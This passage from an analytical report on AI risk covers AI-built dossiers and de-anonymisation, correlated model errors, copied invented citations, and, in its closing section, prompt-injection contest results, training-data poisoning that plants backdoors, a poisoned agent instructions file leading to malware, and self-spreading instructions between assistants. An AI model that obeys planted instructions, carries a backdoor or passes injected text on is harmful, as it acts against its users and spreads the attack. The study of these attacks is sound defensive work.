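Even when the risk is an old one, a fall in the price of compiling a dossier can cause a jump in harm. Suppose a blackmailer expects to get $500 out of a typical victim. If the price of a dossier falls from $2,200 to $100, blackmailing typical victims becomes profitable, and the number of victims could go from almost none to as many as the blackmailer can handle. The added risk is much smaller for politicians and celebrities, whose secrets were always worth $2,200 to somebody. Most of it falls on ordinary people, because investigating them used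 to cost more than a blackmailer could recover.

Lawyers call the protection people get when public information about them is hard to find "practical obscurity", and courts have treated its loss as a harm. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove a link to a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. The notice had always been public, but it had become easier for a stranger to find it and combine it with other information about him.

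The comparison with investigators mostly doesn't show an ability that people lacked before, since the agent matched their score for less money, and they might also have reached 78% with more hours. Lermen and colleagues say much the same about their own work, where a skilled investigator would recognise the clues and the models make them cheap to use. Their rise from 0.1% to 45% is a jump in ability compared with older software, but the models only save labour compared with a human who has a free week. For mass surveillance, the older software is the better baseline because no government could hire enough humans to do the work.

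The best candidate for a new ability is identifying an author from a single text. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to do this without web access or a list of suspects. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Iyyer did not test human experts, but probably no expert could do this for thousands of strangers. Success depends on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training, so people who have published little are still fairly safe.

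These studies measure what an attacker could learn, but none of them counts victims. Expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are and what they do next. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that xAI's Grok had revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. Combining information with AI also has benefits. In the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*, journalists describe using agents to search ten thousand Russian social media posts for an investigation of nationalist vigilantes, which they might not otherwise have had time to do. Nobody knows how many stalkers, blackmailers and secret policemen now find an investigation worthwhile, and a full estimate of the incremental risk would need that number.

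There is also less evidence that employees create new risk by pasting harmless facts into a chatbot. The facts can combine only if a person or system has access to them together, such as a shared assistant with a common memory, a dishonest insider at the provider, or a thief who steals the logs. If the conversations stay separate, the risk from a thousand of them may be no more than a thousand times the risk from one. The smartphone study is the closest evidence, but it involved a single app that had permission to read everything.

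### If any fact could complete the mosaic

People who fought the US government over secrecy have long objected to all reasoning of this kind. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) accepts that insignificant information can become significant in combination, and calls this uncontroversial as a fact about the world. It becomes a problem when someone uses it as an argument, because almost any document could be the missing piece of some mosaic. An agency that wants to withhold a document can say so without naming the other pieces, and a judge cannot prove it wrong.

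Pozen thought the theory was essentially valid, but found that agencies had applied it more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001, and in ways that nobody could falsify. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. Charles Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, went further, arguing in an interview with Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding whatever the government considers dangerous.

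AI makes this abuse easier, because an official can now add that a future model will find the connection even if no human could. The executive order offers some protection. Officials must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause, may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. It seems reasonable that anyone who cites aggregation as a risk of AI should likewise be able to say what the combined facts would reveal, who could gather them, and how much of the work AI would save.

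The arithmetic of the 28 facts also suggests that keeping some of them secret offers little protection. Withholding one only doubles the list of candidates, from about one person to about two. Getting back to a list of a thousand means withholding ten, and the attacker can often find substitutes. One volunteer in the study by Paleka and colleagues instead planted false facts online, including a changed birth year, a changed home town and an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements. According to 爱范儿, the agent noted in its dossier that the target was deliberately leaving misleading information. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking on her used an extra 5% of the budget.

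## What happens when many people rely on AI that errs in the same way?

When many people rely on the same AI, they can all be wrong on the same cases. These correlated errors can make rare disasters more likely even when the AI is wrong less often than the people who use it. But people's errors were correlated long before AI, so the incremental risk depends on how much AI changes the correlation.

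### A hundred offices with one adviser

Suppose each of a hundred offices has a 1% chance of making an error on a given day. On average, the offices make one error a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that all hundred offices err on the same day is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, so in practice it will never happen.

Now suppose all hundred offices follow the same AI, which is wrong on 1% of days. They still average one error a day between them, but they all err together on about one day in a hundred and make no errors on the rest.

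If every error costs $1,000 regardless of how many others occur, the expected loss is $1,000 a day in both cases and only the tail risk differs. But simultaneous errors often do more harm than the same errors spread over a year. For example, one office in trouble can borrow staff from the other 99, unless they are all in trouble too. If the harm each day is the square of the number of errors, the expected harm is about 2 units a day with independent errors. With identical errors it is 100 units a day, because there is a 1% chance of 100², or 10,000, units of harm.

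Real offices fall somewhere in between. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 if one office's error is no guide to another's and 1 if they always err together. For *n* offices that each err with probability *p*, the expected square of the number of errors is:

(*np*)² + *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the expected harm from 2 units to about 12. A hundred offices make 4,950 pairs, so even a slight tendency for each pair to err together has a large effect. The second term is the variance of the number of errors. Hatmi uses a formula of the same form as this term to explain how a firm's losses can become more extreme while its staff make fewer errors on average.

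### What a second opinion is worth

Correlation also weakens the checks meant to catch errors. Suppose five analysts vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five will be right 94% of the time. If they all repeat the same AI's answer, the vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single analyst.

A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent opinions that a panel of *n* is worth:

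effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Ten analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent analysts. Adding more analysts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so the limit here is 2.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models.

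The majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. A majority vote of independent models of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step first raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

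Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same kind of task. This comparison is biased in the humans' favor because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave, so the test could not record a case where most people were wrong together.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the broadest comparison, using multiple-choice questions. Two good models will agree on many right answers, so the team looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

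Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Comparing how often different pairs of models share errors is more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as one would expect. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve and make fewer mistakes, the mistakes that remain may be more alike.

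When models make the same errors, consulting several of them helps less. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time. The best single model scored 90.5%, so a lawyer who knew which model was best would have done better to ask it alone than to follow the majority.

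Pairing models from different companies may help less than a buyer would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If both accept false claims at the same rate *p*, the chance that they both accept a given one is:

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Researchers tested 15 open models from five families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these mixed pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. When the researchers read the verdicts a second way, mixed pairs accepted the same false claim slightly more often than same-family pairs.

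For a pair of models, accuracy can matter more than independence for reducing shared errors. If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they err together on 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 2.0%.

The correlation between pairs of models can understate the risk that a larger group will all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended problems in maths, code and science, every model failed 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlation implied. All the models fail on a few of the same problems, and an average over pairs does not reveal them.

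Diversity can still help if the models are about equally good. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of models to forecast world events. Many leading models made nearly the same predictions, so adding another of them helped little. The strongest combinations relied heavily on Grok 4, whose predictions differed more from the rest.

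In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, which would make the three worth only 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation calls for some caution because an error here is the gap between the forecast and what happened. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are off by 70 points, even though all of them may have reasoned well. Surprising outcomes will therefore push up the correlation between any forecasters, human or machine. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the human figures come from a different study.

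### Do people who share a model reach the same conclusions?

Models can share errors without passing them on to their users, because users ask different questions and the same model can give different answers to the same question.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents built on two Claude models tested six hypotheses with the same stock-market data. Their estimates varied widely, mostly because the agents chose to measure different things. Written reviews from other AI agents hardly reduced the spread. After each agent saw the group's five highest-rated papers, the spread collapsed because the agents imitated those papers.

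*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human researchers. Seventy-three research teams had earlier used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and had chosen very different methods. Twenty runs of OpenAI's Codex were about as varied in method as the human teams. Twenty runs of Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models. Both agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human teams' estimates.

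There is more evidence of sameness in creative work. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises a large test by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who found that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. They named this effect the "Artificial Hivemind". Hatmi describes an experiment in which nine people who asked ChatGPT to help them invent a toy all named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

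However, people who produce similar text may still think differently. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code submitted to data-science contests between 2019 and 2026. The text of the code became more alike, and more programmers chose 42 as their random seed, for example. But Burtch found no evidence that their approaches to the problems had converged.

Correlated error depends most on whether people follow the AI when it is wrong. Hatmi cites an experiment in which 1,372 people followed wrong advice from an AI about 80% of the time. If a hundred analysts behaved the same way, around eighty would repeat each of the AI's mistakes.

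In an experiment reported in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. But the experiment covered only one company's share price, and the optimists might have been right on another occasion.

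Other evidence on accuracy is more favorable to AI. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reviews a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the assistant was instructed to be overconfident. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) reports a mixed result for financial analysts, whose accuracy fell when they used AI under a heavy workload. Neither result shows whether people's remaining errors became more alike.

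Spiro looked for that effect in the forecasts of real people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but movement towards the correct answer explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out. The forecasters were also unusually skilled and beat all three models, so they had little reason to copy them.

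### When a better shared system leaves everyone worse off

When everyone in a field uses the same algorithm, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. One danger is a sudden failure that affects every user at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can also lower the quality of decisions when nothing unusual happens, even if the shared algorithm is the most accurate one available.

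In a simplified example with invented numbers, two firms are hiring and one candidate is outstanding. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm has its own test, which identifies her 70% of the time, and the tests err independently. At least one firm identifies her 91% of the time, so each has a 45.5% chance of hiring her.

A vendor then offers a better test that identifies her 85% of the time. If one firm buys it, that firm's chance rises to about 55% and its rival's falls to about 40%. If the rival buys it too, both firms have a 42.5% chance. Each firm has made the best choice available, but both are worse off than when they started, because when the shared test misses her, neither firm is using a different test that might identify her.

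This happens only when the shared test's accuracy is within a certain range, about 82% to 91% in the example. Above that range, sharing the test benefits both firms, and below it, at least one firm would do better to keep its own test. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under fairly general assumptions, some such range exists no matter how good the private tests are.

Raghavan has since argued that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the models that favour diversity assume independent errors, but human recruiters share biases, such as favouring attractive candidates. Firms can also profit by looking for people the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof that when firms choose freely, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is usually much smaller.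 *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that, in its own model of hiring, monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

Another fear is that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview their top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% when employers ranked people at random. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so about as many people end up without one. This seems right about the total, but it doesn't help an applicant whom every model ranks low for the same bad reason.

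In the simulations, the best system was a shared one that averaged every firm's separate estimate. Sharing a system is therefore a problem when the system has less information than the separate judgments it replaces. A panel of nine language models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones would be a poor substitute for that average.

The reassuring results depend on competition, which is weaker in government. A firm that hires an excellent candidate whom others overlooked soon benefits, but an intelligence agency that correctly dissents may wait years for anyone to notice, and until then it stands out for disagreeing.

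### Intelligence agencies already err together

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. A Senate inquiry in 2004 concluded that a shared presumption had led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof.

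The analysts also relied on the same source. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA could not interview until after the invasion. His story reached analysts as around a hundred separate reports, which made it look better supported than it was.

Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, describes a similar failure in Israel. Before the October 1973 war, Israeli intelligence discounted reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations because it assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone.

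These analysts made the same error without any AI, so the baseline correlation between analysts' errors is well above zero. It is also below one, because some analysts disagreed. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the judgment about the nuclear programme, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. Both were right, and the full assessment included their dissents.

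The incremental risk of giving every agency the same AI depends on what it does to both accuracy and correlation. The formula for two models works equally well for two agencies. The numbers here are invented:

| | Each agency is wrong | Correlation | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| Shared AI, large gain in accuracy | 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% |
| Shared AI, small gain in accuracy | 15% | 0.6 | 9.9% |

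The AI doubles the correlation in both of the lower rows. If it also cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%, the agencies are wrong together less often than before. If it cuts the error rate only to 15%, they are wrong together more often, even though each agency would see an improvement in its own records. The break-even point is an error rate of about 13.5%. Neither the higher correlation nor the better accuracy is enough on its own to show whether the risk went up or down.

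No public study seems to have measured these quantities for intelligence analysts. The nearest evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that American intelligence funded. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reanalysed data from 6,608 of its forecasters and found that three forecasters were all wrong together 2.7 times as often as three independent forecasters of the same accuracy would have been.

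In the same data, forecasters on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together more often than forecasters on different teams, by 15% for pairs and 21% for groups of three. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Similarly, the 150 AI agents disagreed while they worked alone and converged once they had read the same five papers. In both cases, seeing the same conclusions appears to have aligned people or agents more than having the same training or underlying model.

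For intelligence work, this makes the choice of what analysts read at least as important as the choice of model. The CIA plans to have AI help draft key judgments. Graves worries more about an earlier step, where an AI agent selects, ranks and summarises reports before an analyst has read any. An analyst can challenge a draft but can't easily notice a report that the agent left out. Ten agencies using ten different models might still make the same error if all the models are given the same AI-written summary.

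Many people already share such systems. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US military's platform GenAI.mil has over 1.3 million users, and that defence and security agencies use AI for tasks including intelligence analysis. Presumably few of those users are analysts, but a flaw in such a system could affect many offices on the same day, and an adversary who found the flaw could exploit it.

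AI could also make analysts less alike. An agency can easily ask it for the best case against the prevailing view, which few people in 2002 had the time or incentive to write. The experiment on immigration data offers some support. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to take the view of a researcher opposed to immigration, the agents changed their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts hardly moved. Human researchers with such views had reached different estimates from the same data.

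An explicit instruction to look for support, however, raised the share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, although the underlying estimates barely changed. If an agency put a presumption like the one in 2002 into the standard instructions for its AI, every analyst using that AI could receive the same wrong conclusion, along with sound statistics that did not support it.

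### False citations that people copy

Language models sometimes cite papers or court cases that do not exist. When a writer publishes one of these citations, later writers may copy it without looking it up, and each copy makes it look more genuine.

How far an invented reference spreads depends on how many new documents, on average, copy it from each document that contains it. If that number is 0.5, one invented reference ends up in 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 documents. At 0.9 it ends up in 10. At 1 or above it keeps spreading for as long as there are new documents to copy it. Doubling the number of invented references doubles the total, but a small rise in the rate of copying can multiply it.

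People were copying false references before AI. The publisher Elsevier once used an invented article, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format a reference. By 2017 nearly 400 papers had cited it, according to the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing. AI adds many more invented references, and they look like relevant research rather than text left over from a template.

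Several audits have tried to count fabricated references. The largest, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), checked 111 million references and estimated that at least 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, said in an interview on the Chinese site Huxiu that publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz began the project after a journal editor caught a false reference that a chatbot had added to one of his own articles. He had checked the references himself without noticing it.

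Researchers who study language models have the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented citation at three leading conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.

The detectors make mistakes too. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that 17% of the references in a sample of AI survey papers were phantoms. Most of these appeared because the software had extracted references incorrectly, and the corrected figure is about 0.14%.

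Even accurate counts mostly show how often AI invents references, not how often people copy them, because the totals would rise with the use of AI even if nobody copied anything. Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that fabrications move from legal briefs into court opinions and from there into further briefs. He cites a database that had recorded 979 court cases involving AI fabrications by March 2026, but it includes only cases where somebody noticed. Copying is probably rarer in court than in science, because opposing lawyers have a good reason to look up every precedent.

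There are two reasons to expect more copying in future. First, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* points out that invented references enter the databases that people and AI tools use to verify references, so the check is no longer independent of the original error. Second, separate chatbot conversations may produce the same inventions. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports that nonexistent researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen have been appearing in the academic record. If several people's chatbots invent the same expert, a reader who finds her name in several places may take that as confirmation.

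Intelligence agencies are vulnerable to the same kind of copying whenever one assessment relies on an AI summary of another. They were vulnerable to it before, when one defector's story reached them in a hundred reports. Fewer outside readers can catch the copying, because most people who might look up the original are not allowed to see it.

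## How far can one injected instruction or a few poisoned documents spread?

Invented citations can spread without anyone intending harm, but an attacker can also plant text on purpose. Planted text can cause large-scale damage in three ways. The attacker can keep trying against one system until something works, plant one text where many systems will read it, or write an instruction that each affected system passes on to others. The risk grows differently in each case, and only self-spreading instructions can grow like an epidemic, though discussions of AI security often treat all three as the same.

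### Trying again until something works

Suppose each attempt at prompt injection has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. If *p* is the chance per attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A thousand attempts therefore have a 63% chance of at least one success. Another thousand raise this to 86%, and a third thousand to 95%. The curve levels off because an attacker who is already in gains little from getting in again. If each success does separate harm, such as triggering another fraudulent payment, the relevant measure is the expected number of successes, *n* × *p*, which grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

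The best public figures for *p* come from contests. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report on one run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The contestants hid instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code files. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would build up like this:

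| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The contestants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, so most real attackers would succeed less often. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a one-off attack, and they did not measure how often real attacks occur. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

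Real attempts are not fully independent, which can make a large difference to how often at least one succeeds. VentureBeat gives figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on its tests of the model. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Presumably some test scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attack. Safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed.

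Newer models resist injection better. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapted to the model's defences succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the best result to date on a Gray Swan benchmark. On a test of direct injection, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which was four months older, according to The Hacker News (2026). But a fivefold improvement helps less against a persistent attacker. In the table, cutting the attacker's success rate per attempt from 0.5% to 0.1% only lowers the chance of a breach in 1,000 attempts from 99% to 63%.

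Attackers can also improve. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find injections, and the company's earlier models were highly vulnerable to it. OpenAI used it to strengthen later models, but a criminal with a similar tool could make a great many attempts cheaply. Any published success rate therefore goes out of date quickly. Gray Swan has repeated its contest through August 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a newer challenge that offers prizes for injections against agents in commercial products.

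### One text, many readers

An attacker who has found an injection that works can put it where thousands of agents will read it. Agents built on the same model tend to respond alike, like the hundred offices with one adviser, but here an attacker chooses the error. If a thousand of these agents read a web page with a hidden instruction, almost all of them may obey it, or almost none.

An attacker with access to the same model can also test injections privately and publish one that works. At a success rate of 0.5%, finding one takes 200 attempts on average. The published text might then work on far more than 0.5% of the agents that read it. Contest success rates are therefore more useful for estimating how many attempts it takes to find an attack than for estimating the share of agents it will work on.

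An attack that works in private tests may fail elsewhere, because agents differ in their tasks, tools and safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. They also published 95 attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen model but failed against every closed model in the contest.

Coding agents are easy to reach this way because they share a lot of material. Many read AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for a software project. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that such a file could lead agents to run malware.

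Each additional reader of a poisoned page adds the same chance of one more victim, so the expected number of victims grows in proportion to the number of readers. The harm can still compound if the victims depend on one another, as the ten agencies did, or if they all need help on the same day.

### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

A model's training data affects everyone who uses the model, so it reaches more people than any single web page. Data poisoning researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would need to write more documents to poison them, and size alone would offer some protection.

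Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden response that in this case made the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The team trained 72 models in total, including three repeats of each combination and extra runs with half or double the usual amount of text.

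A hundred poisoned documents failed, while 250 worked at every model size and 500 had a similar effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

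This greatly changes how much work an attacker has to do. With documents of the same length, poisoning 0.1% of the data would take about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. It would take about 9 million for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a large commercial model. If a few hundred are enough at every size, one person could write them all, and a bigger training set would give that person more places to plant them.

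The risk from these poisoned documents has a threshold. The first 100 had no measurable effect, and the backdoor appeared somewhere between 100 and 250. A test with only 100 documents would have made the model look safe.

But the study did not show that 250 documents could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Producing gibberish is one of the least harmful things a backdoor could do. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted at this stage survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

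Anthropic adds in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The experiments also didn't test how an attacker would get poisoned documents into a developer's training data. Anthropic thinks this was always an attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

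Later experiments have filled some of these gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. When the trigger appeared, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command in 92.7% of test tasks, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor. A backdoor can therefore survive later training and cause a seriously harmful action.

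These percentages partly reflect repetition, because a task counted as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts worked. With a different kind of trigger, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%. Also, 0.1% of this training data was 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 in the earlier study. Hu and colleagues still saw some success at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier figure. However, all three of their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grows.

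Model size had the opposite effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which examined an attack with a subtler goal. The researchers added poisoned public discussions to the training data to make models prefer one named entity to another. After further training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models about ten and twenty times its size kept less than 15%. The effect also grew much more slowly than the amount of poison. In the smallest model, before the further training, a hundred times as much poison shifted the preference only about six times as far.

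Dilution does help against another kind of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text when part of its training data is corrupted. The loss of quality rose as a power of the poisoned share, without the sharp threshold of the gibberish backdoor. The same number of bad documents would therefore do less of this damage in a larger training set. Whether more data protects a model seems to depend on the attacker's goal.

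### Instructions that copy themselves

An injected instruction can spread by itself if each agent that obeys it also passes it on, for instance in an email or a file. Let *R* be the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. While *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent has an expected total size of:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

The arithmetic is the same as for copied citations. A defence that cuts *R* from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks fewer than half of the transmissions but shrinks the expected outbreak by 80%, from 10 agents to 2.

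When *R* is above 1, an outbreak may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until it runs short of new targets. In the simplest standard model of an epidemic, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a large outbreak takes hold, the share of the population it eventually reaches, *z*, satisfies:

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

An epidemic in which each case initially infects an average of 1.1 others (*R* = 1.1) eventually reaches 18% of the population. An *R* of 1.3 raises that to 42%, and 2.1 raises it to 82%. Small changes in *R* greatly affect the total when *R* is near 1, but make very little difference when it is 5 or more, because almost everyone is affected anyway. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies epidemic models to AI agents.

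Researchers have shown since 2024 that instructions can spread between language models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes experiments in which models passed instructions directly to one another, and others in which email assistants copied instructions from incoming messages into outgoing ones. *Mind Viruses* (2026) measured the spread one generation at a time, by having an infected agent talk to a fixed number of uninfected ones. Simulating every new infection would have become unmanageable because the number of infections could grow exponentially.

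*AgentWorm* (2026) estimated *R* at between 21 and 32, higher than the usual figures for measles. But this is a projection from a model in which each agent contacts five others per cycle and people clean up only 5% of the infected agents each cycle. *R* depends on how people run their agents as well as on the instruction itself. If they cleaned up half of the infected agents each cycle, the same formula would give an *R* of roughly 1.6 to 2.4, and cleaning up a little over 80% would bring even the highest estimate below 1.

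*Share-Borne AI Virus* used a setting closer to office life. Each simulated person had a private assistant with its own memory. The assistants could not contact one another and only read and wrote files that their users exchanged. The researchers planted an instruction in one file and tracked how far the instruction spread in 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people. On average, it reached 38% of the assistants when they all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% when they all ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In groups of 30, with three planted files, it reached 60–80% of the assistants on Luna and 90–100% on the two most vulnerable models.

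In these larger groups, assistants infected early passed the instruction to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. This average, *R*, then fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Although *R* started above 1, infections rose roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, because an assistant could be infected only when its user happened to give it an infected file.

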